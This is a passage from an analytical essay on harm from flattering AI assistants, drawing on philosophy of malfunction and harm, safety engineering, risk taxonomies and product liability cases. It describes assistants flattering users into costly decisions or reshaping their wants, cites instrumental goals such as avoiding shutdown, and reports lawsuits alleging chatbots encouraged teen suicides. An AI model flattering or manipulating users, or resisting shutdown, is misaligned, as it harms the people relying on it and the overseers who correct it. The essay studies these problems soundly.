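The account works less well for the part that produced the flattery. A part gets its function by contributing to the purpose of the system, and it malfunctions when it fails to make its usual contribution. Suppose a group of weights makes the assistant more encouraging. If this usually helps, for example with nervous students, the group has a function and may have performed it badly for the café owner. But if the group has only ever made answers less honest, it has no function and cannot malfunction. Cummins's account has a similar difficulty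 with a heart that cannot pump. Under the paper's account, the assistant as a whole has still failed, which is probably what a user wants to know.

The definition also has to explain whose purpose counts, since it includes anyone who designs, deploys or uses the system. The café owner used the assistant to find out whether her plan was any good, but another user might open it every evening to hear that he is brilliant. Taken literally, the definition makes flattering him one of the assistant's functions, just as it would make a shoe heel a hammer once someone drove in a nail with it. Floridi and colleagues avoid this result by excluding uses that neither the designer nor common usage sanctions, so a telephone does not count as a bad doorstop. But that exclusion may not rule out flattery, because asking an assistant for encouragement is already quite common.

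### Working by its actual structure

People can describe these conflicts without deciding which function is the real one. They can describe what a system does, state separately what they want it for, and then ask whether it still serves that purpose.

Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, discuss medical image classifiers that take shortcuts by relying on non-medical information in their training images. People usually discover the shortcut only when a classifier starts to misclassify images that lack that information. The classifier itself hasn't changed; it is still using the same association, which is no longer useful. An assistant could do something similar if it actually learned to produce answers that please people. On many subjects a pleasing answer is also a good one, so the difference becomes obvious only in cases where they conflict,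 such as when someone submits a bad plan that she is proud of.

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) makes a related point, drawing on Aristotle, who observed that a wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. People impose a purpose on the wood, but the wood keeps its own properties. An artefact can therefore malfunction relative to what people intended while operating entirely according to its structure. The till program, for example, is meant to multiply, but its structure makes it add.

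Fourie discusses instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, which could help an AI system achieve almost any other goal. He thinks they can arise in two ways. Some follow from the purpose people have imposed, because a system that pursues it for long enough in a certain environment will need certain means. Others come from chance combinations of training, user input and the setting where people use the system. The two explanations of the flattering answers differ similarly. Flattery is a predictable means to approval if people approve of praise itself, but if they approve of warmth, the model flatters them only because warm answers happened to be flattering in its training data.

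He concludes that people should treat instrumental goals as features to manage rather than failures to eliminate. That may be good advice about acquiring resources, but it would be too pessimistic about flattery. In the invented example, training favoured flattery only because raters approved of it 15 percentage points more often. If the developers gave them a minute to compare the customer numbers with the size of the village, approval of the flattering answer might fall from 75 per cent to 40 per cent, and the same procedure would then favour the honest answer.

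## When is a user harmed by getting what they asked for?

A rater who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer has usually got what she wanted at that moment. So had the café owner, who enjoyed the praise and signed the lease. Whether an answer harmed someone who asked for it and liked it depends on what harm is and what we compare the answer with.

### Worse off than otherwise

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes the counterfactual comparative account as the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it.

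Suppose the café owner's brother was about to ring and tell her the plan was brilliant, but didn't because the assistant had already encouraged her. Without the assistant, she would have listened to him and signed anyway, so the account implies that the assistant did her no harm. That seems wrong, and philosophers call this problem pre-emption. *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, by Johansson and Risberg, gives an example in which the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, but would otherwise have sprayed it in both. The Joker has plainly harmed Batman, even though Batman would otherwise have been worse off.

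The account's definition of harm can also be too broad. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a standard example in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but Batman has only failed to benefit him. If this were harm, an assistant would harm its users whenever it left out a useful tip.

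### Bad states and interests

Other philosophers say that to harm someone is to cause her to be in a bad state. Elizabeth Harman's list of such states includes pain, disease, disability and death. This account gives the right answer in both of Batman's cases, because tear gas causes pain regardless of what the Joker would have done next, and owning no golf clubs is not a bad state. But Richens and colleagues point out that a thief who steals half of someone's lottery winnings has harmed her, even though the other half leaves her in a very good state. If the café owner had a second fortune in the bank, she too could lose her savings without ending up in a bad state.

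Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, counts a person as suffering a harm if she is either worse off or badly off. This covers the lottery winner, but applying it still requires saying what she is worse off than. Johansson and Risberg propose that to harm someone is to affect her well-being adversely. Their proposal gives sensible answers about the Joker and the golf clubs, but they do not analyse "adversely affect", so it would do little to settle an argument between the café owner and the company.

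In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defines harming a person as thwarting her interests. She has an interest in something if she stands to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. Welfare interests, such as health and enough money, are things people need whatever their goals. Ulterior interests come from stable, long-range goals, such as raising a family or writing a book.

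In Feinberg's view, even a strong want may not create an interest. A football fan with no bet on the match may badly want his team to win without having a stake in the result. A passing desire, such as wanting to go to the cinema, cannot create an ulterior interest. The café owner's wish to hear something nice about her plan was probably a passing desire. Her savings were a welfare interest, and a lasting business was an ulterior one, so the answer could give her what she wanted and still harm her.

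Feinberg adds that only human beings can invade someone's interests in the legal sense, so an earthquake can ruin a person without invading their interests. If he is right, the user's complaint is against the people who made the assistant, not the assistant. A more serious difficulty is that ulterior interests depend on what people want, so anyone who can change a person's wants can apparently remove the interest instead of setting it back.

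### Putting numbers on harm

Richens and colleagues turn the counterfactual account into a formula. They compare what someone did with a chosen default action, which need not be doing nothing. With a small number of possible outcomes, the harm is:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

- *h* is the amount of harm.
- *a* is the action, here the flattering answer, and *ā* is the default action.
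- *x* is the context, which the action cannot affect, such as the size of the village.
- *y* is what actually happened. Y(ā) is the outcome that the default action would have produced, and *y′* is one possible value of it. The sign Σ means adding up the results for every *y′*.
- *P* is the probability of *y′* under the default action, given everything that actually happened.
- *U* is the user's utility, or how good an outcome is for her.
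- max{0, …} replaces negative differences with zero, so that only outcomes in which she would have been better off count.

Suppose the café owner had £40,000, and let her utility, *U*, be the number of thousands of pounds she has left a year later. She lost everything, so *U* is 0. If she had not signed the lease, it would have been 40. Suppose also that, without an assistant, there is a 30 per cent chance she would have decided against the café. The harm is then 0.3 × (40 − 0) + 0.7 × (0 − 0) = 12, or £12,000. These figures and those below are invented.

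| Default action | Chance that she would have kept her savings | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No assistant | 30% | £12,000 |
| A blunter assistant | 80% | £32,000 |
| A kind friend who hates to disappoint her | 10% | £4,000 |
| The assistant's usual flattering answer | 0% | £0 |

She lost £40,000 in every row, but the harm varies because it depends on what she would probably have done after getting a different answer, or none. Even "no assistant" could mean different things. If she would have taken the plan to an accountant instead, the chance in the first row might be 70 per cent and the harm £28,000.

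*The Real Problem with Counterfactual Accounts of Harm* objects that in most ordinary cases there is no fact about whether the victim would have been better off otherwise. Perhaps nothing about the café owner settled whether she would have signed after a blunter answer. We could reasonably give a probability instead, but something would still have to make 80 per cent more accurate than 50 per cent.

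A trial would help, but it might not be enough. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second cures 80 per cent and kills the others. Both treatments have an 80 per cent survival rate, so comparing survival rates would not reveal the difference between them. The first treatment kills no one, but half of the patients killed by the second, or 10 per cent of all patients, would have recovered untreated. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second.

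The formula for benefit is the same with the two utilities reversed. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the average improvement over the default action, which is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for both treatments. The first has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, while the second has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. An assistant could likewise improve its users' decisions on average while seriously harming some people who would have done fine without it.

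Many people would prefer the first treatment. *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (Shiffrin, 2012) observes that preventing harm seems to matter more morally than providing a comparable or even greater benefit. Richens and colleagues allow for this by subtracting λ*h* from the utility, where λ is the extra weight someone gives to harm.

In one example, Alice has invested $80 and asks an AI assistant to manage it. If the assistant simply maximises her expected return, as many investors would say they want, it multiplies her investment by 20, the most it can. A $100 loss then becomes a $2,000 loss. An assistant that avoids risk in the usual sense may cancel the investment, even though it could have made a trade that added a guaranteed $10. An assistant that gives enough weight to harm makes that trade.

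Richens and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that any objective based only on actual outcomes, including one based on users' feedback, will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in circumstances. Developers therefore cannot rule out this problem just by finding a better way to score outcomes, though the proof does not show that such a change is likely.

### Choosing the comparison

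The company might say that the last row of the table is the right one, because the assistant normally provides flattery. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute about a hospital system that is better than doctors at finding brain tumours but misses an operable one, and the patient dies. The family compares this with what a doctor would have found. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy.

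They think this is a weakness of default actions. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction, the treatment clearly harmed him, but the formula gives a harm of zero if following the guidelines is the default. Richens and colleagues answer that people would naturally compare the treatment with no treatment here. That is sensible, but it means someone has to choose the right default before using the formula.

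Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility instead. On their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- the outcome is worse for her than the default level; and
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

Robin has no reason to expect golf clubs, so not having any doesn't put him below his default level. Getting no tip does put an American waiter below his default level, because tips are a normal part of his income, but it may not do so for a waiter in a country without tipping.

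Their test for causation also handles the case of the helpful brother. It allows us to hold fixed other things that actually happened, such as the brother's silence, while imagining that the assistant gave no praise. The café owner would then not have signed, so the praise caused her loss. Richens and colleagues can get the same result by leaving out the assistant's effect on the brother, but they object to allowing this in every case. They imagine an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. A sniper then shoots the soldier, and a second sniper would have shot him if the officer had tried. If we hold fixed that the second sniper did not shoot, a rescue would have worked, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

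Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* holds that one person harms another just in case he leaves her worse off than if he had done nothing. This gives the right answer about the Joker, who could have left Batman alone. But it sets too low a standard for an adviser. If the assistant's answer was slightly better than silence, the account implies that it did no harm, even if one more sentence would have saved the user £40,000.

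*The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* (Thieme, 2024) argues that a situation raises particular questions about what would be good for a person, and that only some alternatives are relevant to those questions. This seems the most useful approach here. Someone deciding whether to use an assistant should compare it with whatever she would do without one, while someone judging its design should compare it with a blunter assistant that its makers could have built. A friend is a good comparison for a person who used to ask friends for advice and now asks the assistant.

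The philosopher Alastair Norcross goes further and denies that there are fundamental moral facts of the form "act A harms person X". He thinks there are only facts about whether an act is worse for someone than a particular alternative. *Some Acts Really Harm* (2025) objects that courts and people who want to avoid harming others need a definite answer about whether an act is harmful. The café owner and the company could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about what the company owes her. If the company told users to expect candid advice, she has a good argument for the second row.

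### One more crisp

The café owner made a single request, but other users make hundreds of small ones that each seem to show what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a user to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A considerate host might refill the bowl, not knowing that the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

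Their model concerns social media and similar platforms. It divides the user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, who together go through a series of posts or videos. After each item, there is a probability *p* that the impulsive self wants another, in which case the user continues without thinking. Otherwise, the thoughtful self decides whether to leave. It gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and *q* is the probability, after each item, that it still wants to continue. The user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing in that time. The expected length of a visit and its expected value to the thoughtful self are:

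length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when the thoughtful self is enjoying the visit, and the second covers the time when it wants to leave and can't. If the expected value is negative, the thoughtful self avoids the platform altogether. Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8.

| p | Expected items | Expected value |
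| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that can change only *p* and wants the longest visits will set *p* to 5/6. Its users then get nothing out of it, even if its owners want to please them and believe longer visits are a sign of pleasure. If *p* rises any further, the users suddenly leave. Longer visits can also be a good sign, because visits get longer if *q* rises and the thoughtful self stays interested. The platform can't tell from the length of a visit alone whether *p* or *q* has risen. A high *p* isn't always bad, since some content appeals to both selves.

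When *p* is 5/6, the user is exactly as well off, on average, as she would be without the platform. By that comparison, the platform has only failed to benefit her. Compared with the same platform at a *p* of 0, she is worse off by 5. In this model, a platform cannot leave people worse off on average than they would be without it, because the thoughtful self can predict what a visit will be like and avoids bad ones. Real users may predict this less well.

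An assistant can present a similar problem. Typing a question takes more thought than watching the next video, so *p* may be lower, but an assistant could raise it by ending each reply with a tempting offer to continue. A thumbs-up is also an immediate reaction, so it records how the café owner felt about the praise before she had paid any rent.

### When the wants themselves change

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the thoughtful self knows what it wants and keeps wanting it. They note that their model, unlike models of addiction, leaves out how past consumption changes how much a person will enjoy things in the future. An assistant might also change what its user cares about.

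Suppose Ruth wants to write a novel that strangers will enjoy. An assistant praises every chapter, and after a year she no longer cares about publishing the book. She likes writing a few pages each evening and reading the assistant's reply. Without the assistant, she would have joined a writing group, endured some criticism and published the book. Her old wants would rate publication at 9 out of 10 and the evenings of praise at 3, while her new wants rate publication at 4 and the evenings at 8.

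By her old wants she is 6 points worse off, and by her new ones she is 4 points better off. If each life is judged by the wants she would have while living it, she is 1 point worse off, at 8 instead of 9, but only if the two sets of scores use the same scale. The formula for harm contains a single *U* and doesn't specify how to choose it. Beckers and colleagues also leave the choice open. They say that if a parent refuses a child ice cream, one might use the parent's view of what is good for the child.

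Feinberg holds that when wants of this sort change, the interests based on them change too. Ruth no longer has an interest in publishing that anyone could set back. But he also says that corrupting a person can harm him if he already had an interest in being good. Similarly, the praise may have harmed Ruth while she still had her ambition, if she would have hated the thought of losing it. She also keeps her welfare interests, whatever she wants. If she stopped seeing a doctor because the evenings were so pleasant, the harm would be easy to identify.

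However, people's wants change all the time, often for the better, and a good teacher might also have persuaded Ruth to care less about publication. One difference is that the assistant misled her about her chapters, so one test is whether she would keep her new wants if she knew that it would have praised anything. There is a strong case that it harmed her if she would be dismayed, but a much weaker one if she would laugh and carry on writing.

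### Who decides what she really wants?

A critic might call all this paternalistic, since the café owner is an adult who liked her answer and a company would be presumptuous to decide that she needed a different one. Feinberg was a leading opponent of hard paternalism, which means overruling a person's voluntary choices for her own good. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that he thought each person has a right to decide what to do with her own life where other people's interests are not directly involved. He was writing about criminal law, and an assistant cannot imprison anyone, but millions of people may use it and most of them did not ask it to protect them from their own choices.

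The usual reply is that the user's own goals set the standard. The café owner asked about her plan because she wanted a business that would last. An assistant that mentions the size of the village helps her towards that goal, and she can still sign the lease. This reply works in her case because she loses nothing by hearing the number, apart from some brief disappointment.

When a user's goal is unclear, an assistant has little to go on except her messages and clicks. It could ask whether she wants honest criticism, but people who say yes may still press thumbs-down when they get it.

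A user's considered goals may conflict with each other. Suppose she has dreamed of opening a café for twenty years and would rather go broke running it than keep her job, but she also wants to leave some money to her daughter. An assistant can give her the financial figures once, but her own goals don't settle how hard it should argue. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the thoughtful self's preferences as the person's actual ones, which is reasonable when someone is deciding whether to eat more crisps. But a man who has worked every weekend for thirty years may come to think he should sometimes have followed his impulses instead.

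Some people want flattery after thinking it over. An actor who asks an assistant to tell him he is wonderful two minutes before he goes on stage has a sensible goal, and praise serves it. If he asks for the same thing every evening for years, and calmly says that this is how he wants to live, an objector can no longer appeal to his considered goal. She could still say that more honesty would make his life better, whatever he wants. Feinberg calls this an ideal-regarding view of a person's interests, and he rejects it. Someone who accepts it may be right about the actor, but she isn't judging him only by his own standards. Ruth's case is even harder, because the assistant helped create the goal that she would now cite to defend the assistant.

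### Harm and malfunction come apart

Suppose a damaged memory chip makes the assistant drop the last digit of the village's population, so that 900 becomes 90. The assistant then tells the café owner that her plan is hopeless, so she keeps her £40,000. Even Floridi and colleagues, who deny that software can malfunction, would accept that the hardware malfunctioned here. The malfunction harmed nobody, and it saved her from a bad decision.

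An answer can also do harm when nothing is wrong with the assistant. A user asks for the next train to Leeds, and the assistant correctly tells her it leaves at 8.15. She catches it, the train derails, and she breaks her leg. Without the answer she would have missed the train, so on the counterfactual account the answer harmed her. A well-made cigarette also harms its user without malfunctioning, and that harm is harder to dismiss as bad luck.

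Harm is more relevant to misfunction. One derailment is not a typical effect of using the assistant, and no better design would have prevented it. But if users regularly lose money because of an assistant's praise, and a blunter assistant would be just as useful, their losses are a reason to think that this type of assistant misfunctions. Wakefield holds that a condition must be harmful to count as a disease, but a misfunction need not be harmful, since the squealing car may do nothing worse than annoy its driver.

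## How do safety engineering and product law treat harm without a fault?

Safety engineers and courts both have to deal with products that hurt people without breaking down. Engineers want to prevent further accidents, while courts have to decide who should pay for the harm already done. Each field has its own way of criticising a product whose parts all worked.

### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a product by comparing it with its specification. They validate it by asking whether the specification suits what people need and the conditions in which they will use the product. The till program that adds instead of multiplying fails verification if its specification says to multiply. A till that multiplies correctly could still fail validation if whoever wrote the specification forgot that the shop gives discounts.

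A fatal crash used as an example in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) shows how much can depend on this difference. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was driving near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on when a tractor-trailer crossed the highway in front of it. The car did not brake, and its driver, Joshua Brown, died. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's control system "was not designed to, and could not," identify the truck.

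Suppose the specification required the car to follow vehicles in its own lane and to brake when they slowed down. Engineers could have tested this thousands of times, and Brown's car would still have passed on the morning of the crash. Validation would have required them to ask what else a driver meets on such a road, including the trucks that often cross highways.

The investigators also criticised the system's design for letting the driver stop paying attention for long periods and use Autopilot in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. Tesla had stressed that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, and the system might have been safe enough with a driver who always did so. Validation has to consider the drivers a car will actually have, including those who get bored.

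Measuring how often an assistant complies with its published specification is a form of verification. Validating the specification requires finding out what happens to people after they read the assistant's answers, which takes much longer than grading short test prompts.

### Accidents with no failed part

Dobbe's chapter applies the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in software-controlled systems. One of her lessons is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A lift with an unreliable motor can be safe if its brakes hold whenever the motor stops. A system with only reliable parts can still be dangerous because of how the parts interact.

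Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The lander probably opened its legs during the descent, as planned, and the movement produced a brief signal in the sensors meant to detect the ground. The software treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs, the sensors and the software each behaved as their designers expected, but the designers had not accounted for how they would interact.

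Leveson therefore starts from hazards instead of broken parts. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to an accident if outside conditions are bad enough. In the Florida crash, the hazard was a car travelling fast while neither its software nor its driver was monitoring crossing traffic. The car could enter that state without anything breaking, and may have done so many times before a truck appeared. Dobbe suggests that designers could make the system detect predictable obstacles such as a crossing truck, restrict it to places where its errors can't be dangerous, or stop drivers from disengaging for so long.

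According to Leveson, a person or program that controls a process needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and an accurate model of how it works. The assistant in the café case could affect the owner's actions but could not observe them after she closed the window, so it never learned about the lease.

Dobbe illustrates these gaps with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. A risk classification system helped select people for investigation. Many families fell deeply into debt and lost their homes or cars. Dobbe argues that the people who built and ran the system should have modelled how a false accusation would affect a family's health and finances, and added safeguards accordingly.

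One might object that this approach only moves the fault. If the system should have kept drivers watching the road, then it failed, even if no component did. Leveson could accept this, because her claim is about components. However, if analysts draw the system's boundary widely enough, almost any harm counts as a system failure. Cigarettes, shops, advertising and smokers form a system that makes people ill, but calling the illness a failure of that system doesn't explain anything about the cigarette. Leveson's method is very good for finding something to change, but the analyst has to decide beforehand which losses are unacceptable.

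### A standard for functions that fall short

In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems malfunction, for example because a cable to the camera has come loose. A separate standard, ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, covers hazards that remain when nothing has broken. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It requires that there be no unreasonable risk from a function whose specification is inadequate or whose performance is too limited for the conditions it operates in.

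The standard came six years after the Florida crash, so Tesla could not have breached it, but its concepts fit the case well:

- The specification was insufficient if it did not require the car to recognise crossing traffic.
- The performance was insufficient if a working camera could not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.
- The bright sky was a triggering condition, a feature of the situation that turns such a weakness into dangerous behaviour.
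- The driver's long inattention was a reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the standard expects engineers to plan for.

Under ISO 21448, engineers describe the function and the conditions in which it will operate, then look for hazards, weaknesses and triggering conditions. If the risk is too high, they can improve the sensors, limit where the function works, or make it harder to misuse. They test the car in known dangerous situations. They also have to search for unknown ones, usually by driving long distances on roads or in simulation. They keep monitoring the cars after release, since no such search is complete.

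The standard applies to road vehicles, not AI assistants, but an assistant's makers could use the same procedure. A user who is proud of a bad plan may be a triggering condition for flattery, and the makers can reasonably foresee that someone will rely on an answer more than the terms of service recommend.

"Malfunction" has a narrower meaning in these standards than it does for Floridi and colleagues, who would probably say that a whole type of car can misfunction if it doesn't brake for crossing trucks and comparable cars do. The standards also rely on a value judgement at the same point as the philosophers do, because they define an unreasonable risk as one that people judge unacceptable in its context, according to society's moral ideas.

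### Where AI risk classifications draw the line

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its malfunctions category covers unreliable behaviour, such as inventing facts or writing faulty code, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. The report discusses reliance on AI and the use of companion apps under systemic risks, in a section on human autonomy.

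So the report does not classify dependence as a malfunction, which makes sense if dependence can develop while an assistant answers every question well. But "systemic" is an odd word for it, since one person could become dependent on an assistant that nobody else used. The café answer is also hard to classify, because it could be an unreliable assessment of a business plan or an example of how an assistant can weaken someone's judgement by agreeing with her.

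*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, presents a scheme of harm mechanisms based on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Hoffmann then checked the scheme against a random sample of 200 cases.

| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Did anyone intend harm? |
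| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm by design | Developers build the system for a harmful purpose | Yes |
| AI misuse | Users turn the system to harm against the developers' intentions | Yes |
| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack changes what the system does | Yes |
| AI failures | The system makes errors, malfunctions or is biased | No |
| Failures of human oversight | People and the system fail as a team | No |
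| Integration harm | Using the system in a particular setting has unintended consequences | No |

An AI system can cause integration harm without an error, an attack or a malicious user. Hoffmann warns that better performance standards can reduce AI failures but will not fix every kind of harm.

She also admits that intention is a matter of degree. Developers may not want to hurt anyone but still recklessly ignore a harm they could easily have foreseen. It is then hard to tell harm by design from integration harm without knowing what happened inside the company. When in doubt, she assumes the harm was unintentional. The puzzle game that makes its players lose sleep could therefore change categories because of a leaked memo, even if the game stayed the same.

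Her study leaves out how AI companions affect human relationships and how overreliance on AI affects education, because such harms rarely occur as separate incidents. Journalists can report a crash on the day it happens, but they have no event to report when a user gradually stops calling her friends. An incident database is therefore likely to undercount these harms.

### Systems that simply don't work

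Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that people who worried about AI, like those who sold it, too often assumed that it worked. MIDAS, an algorithm used in Michigan, had falsely flagged over 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud, and one of them had to file for bankruptcy. New York's transport authority continued a facial recognition programme even after a trial had a reported error rate of 100 per cent.

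"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" examines 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology reportedly caused harm. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others were badly engineered, met conditions after release that their makers had not prepared for, or could not do what the seller claimed. The paper argues that people have to weigh benefits against harms when a product works, but can simply take it off the market when it doesn't.

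This is a useful check on the café case, where someone should find out whether the flattering assistant can assess a business plan at all before anyone debates whether it works as designed. Language models have improved a great deal since 2022, so it is less reasonable now to suspect that an assistant can do nothing useful. But being good at mathematics or programming doesn't prove that it gives good advice about cafés.

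Raji and colleagues also found it hard to define "working". Fitness for the intended use is an incomplete definition because some intended uses are impossible. Meeting the seller's specification is also incomplete because the specification may not solve the buyer's problem. Meeting the expectations of everyone affected seemed too broad to them because it would include almost every ethical complaint about AI. They settled for a list of failures, which includes bad designs and missing safety features. The oven without a heat shield would belong on that list, so their "failure" covers some products that do their main job well.

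### Three kinds of legal defect

American product liability law separates defects in a similar way to the philosophers. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998, recognises three:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. For example, one oven leaves the factory without the heat shield that the drawings require.
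- A design defect exists if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. For example, the drawings do not include a shield.
- A failure to warn exists if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe. For example, the oven is safe with a gap behind it, but the manual doesn't mention the gap.

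Product law distinguishes manufacturing defects, which occur in individual units, from design defects, which are shared by every unit of the same design. Since copies of a model are identical, a person injured by an AI assistant will usually complain about its design or its warnings. The complaint in *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), which a woman filed in San Francisco over the death of Alice Carrier, alleges a design defect and a failure to warn but no manufacturing defect.

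The complaint makes each of these claims twice, once in strict liability and once in negligence. Negligence concerns how carefully the company behaved, whereas strict liability concerns the condition of the product. Lawyers sometimes call strict liability "liability without fault", meaning that the maker need not have been careless, but the product must still be defective.

Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, compared with other designs the maker could have used.

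Suppose a heat shield would add £5 to the cost of each oven and that, without one, one oven in fifty does £1,000 of damage. The shield would prevent an average of £20 of damage per oven, so the design without it is hard to defend. If the shield cost £40, or doubled the oven's heating time, the manufacturer would have a much better case.

California allows either test. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), its Supreme Court also held that once a plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The court later restricted the consumer-expectation test to products about which everyday experience gives people definite expectations of safety. Most people know what to expect of an oven, but it is less clear what an ordinary consumer expects of a chatbot when she tells it about her problems.

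### Reasonable alternatives

The Restatement's requirement of a reasonable alternative design closely resembles Floridi and colleagues' avoidability test for misfunction. Both compare a product with an alternative that someone could have made, but courts have had to settle several details that the philosophical definition leaves open.

The alternative has to be reasonable, not just possible in principle, and courts generally judge this by what makers could have done when they sold the product. Anna's 2005 petrol car therefore does not become defective when clean cars go on sale. The plaintiff does not have to show that anyone was already selling the better design. The Restatement also requires the alternative to be safer overall, so a design that prevents one injury but introduces an equal or greater danger does not count. This covers many of the trade-offs between petrol and electric lawnmowers.

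The law is narrower than the avoidability test in another respect, because it deals only with injuries and damage. The squealing car misfunctions, but its owner cannot sue for personal injury just because the noise annoys her. The law is also wider than Franssen's account of malfunction, since a bystander can sue over a danger that gives the user no practical reason to stop using the product.

In a case about an AI assistant, a plaintiff might propose a version that praises people less, remembers less about them, or ends conversations sooner. She would have to show that this version was safer overall, counting any new harms it caused. A colder assistant might flatter fewer people but also discourage someone in distress from describing what was wrong.

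### The European directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the European Union's product liability rules of 1985. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, so a European court does not have to decide whether an assistant is a product or a service. The directive does not count information by itself as a product, so parties could argue about whether a harmful answer is information or the behaviour of a product.

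A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the product's intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product, for example by updating it, the court also considers the period until that control ends. A company could therefore be responsible for an update that makes an assistant flatter its users, even if the assistant was safe when first released.

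Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one is, or later becomes, available. A claimant can cite a better product as evidence of what people may expect, but that alone is not enough. The claimant's own expectations are not decisive either, because the test is the safety that "a person is entitled to expect". For example, an oven that gets hot is not defective just because its buyer expected it to stay cold.

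Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and they apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. Earlier products stay under the old rules, but an update that substantially modifies a product can count as a new release. A directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another, so a user in a country that missed the deadline would have to rely on that country's existing law. Courts there should interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

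The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised damage to psychological health, some damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the café owner, who lost only money, could not use it to recover her savings even if she proved that the assistant was defective.

### What plaintiffs allege about chatbots

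Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots with fictional personalities, in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026), Garcia alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards to stop him from forming an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot, that this relationship led him to withdraw from his family, and that the service responded inadequately when he mentioned harming himself.

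Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They accuse the company of distributing a defective product that encouraged him, and of failing to warn parents. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denied causing his death, citing his "misuse" of ChatGPT and saying he had broken its terms of service. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

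In an ordinary dispute about a machine, the buyer says it malfunctioned and the maker denies it. Here the plaintiffs' side insists that ChatGPT worked as designed, because that lets them blame the design for the harm. OpenAI's defense about misuse resembles Tesla's about drivers keeping their hands on the wheel. Product law usually requires makers to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, as ISO 21448 does, so a user's breach of the terms of service may not clear OpenAI of liability.

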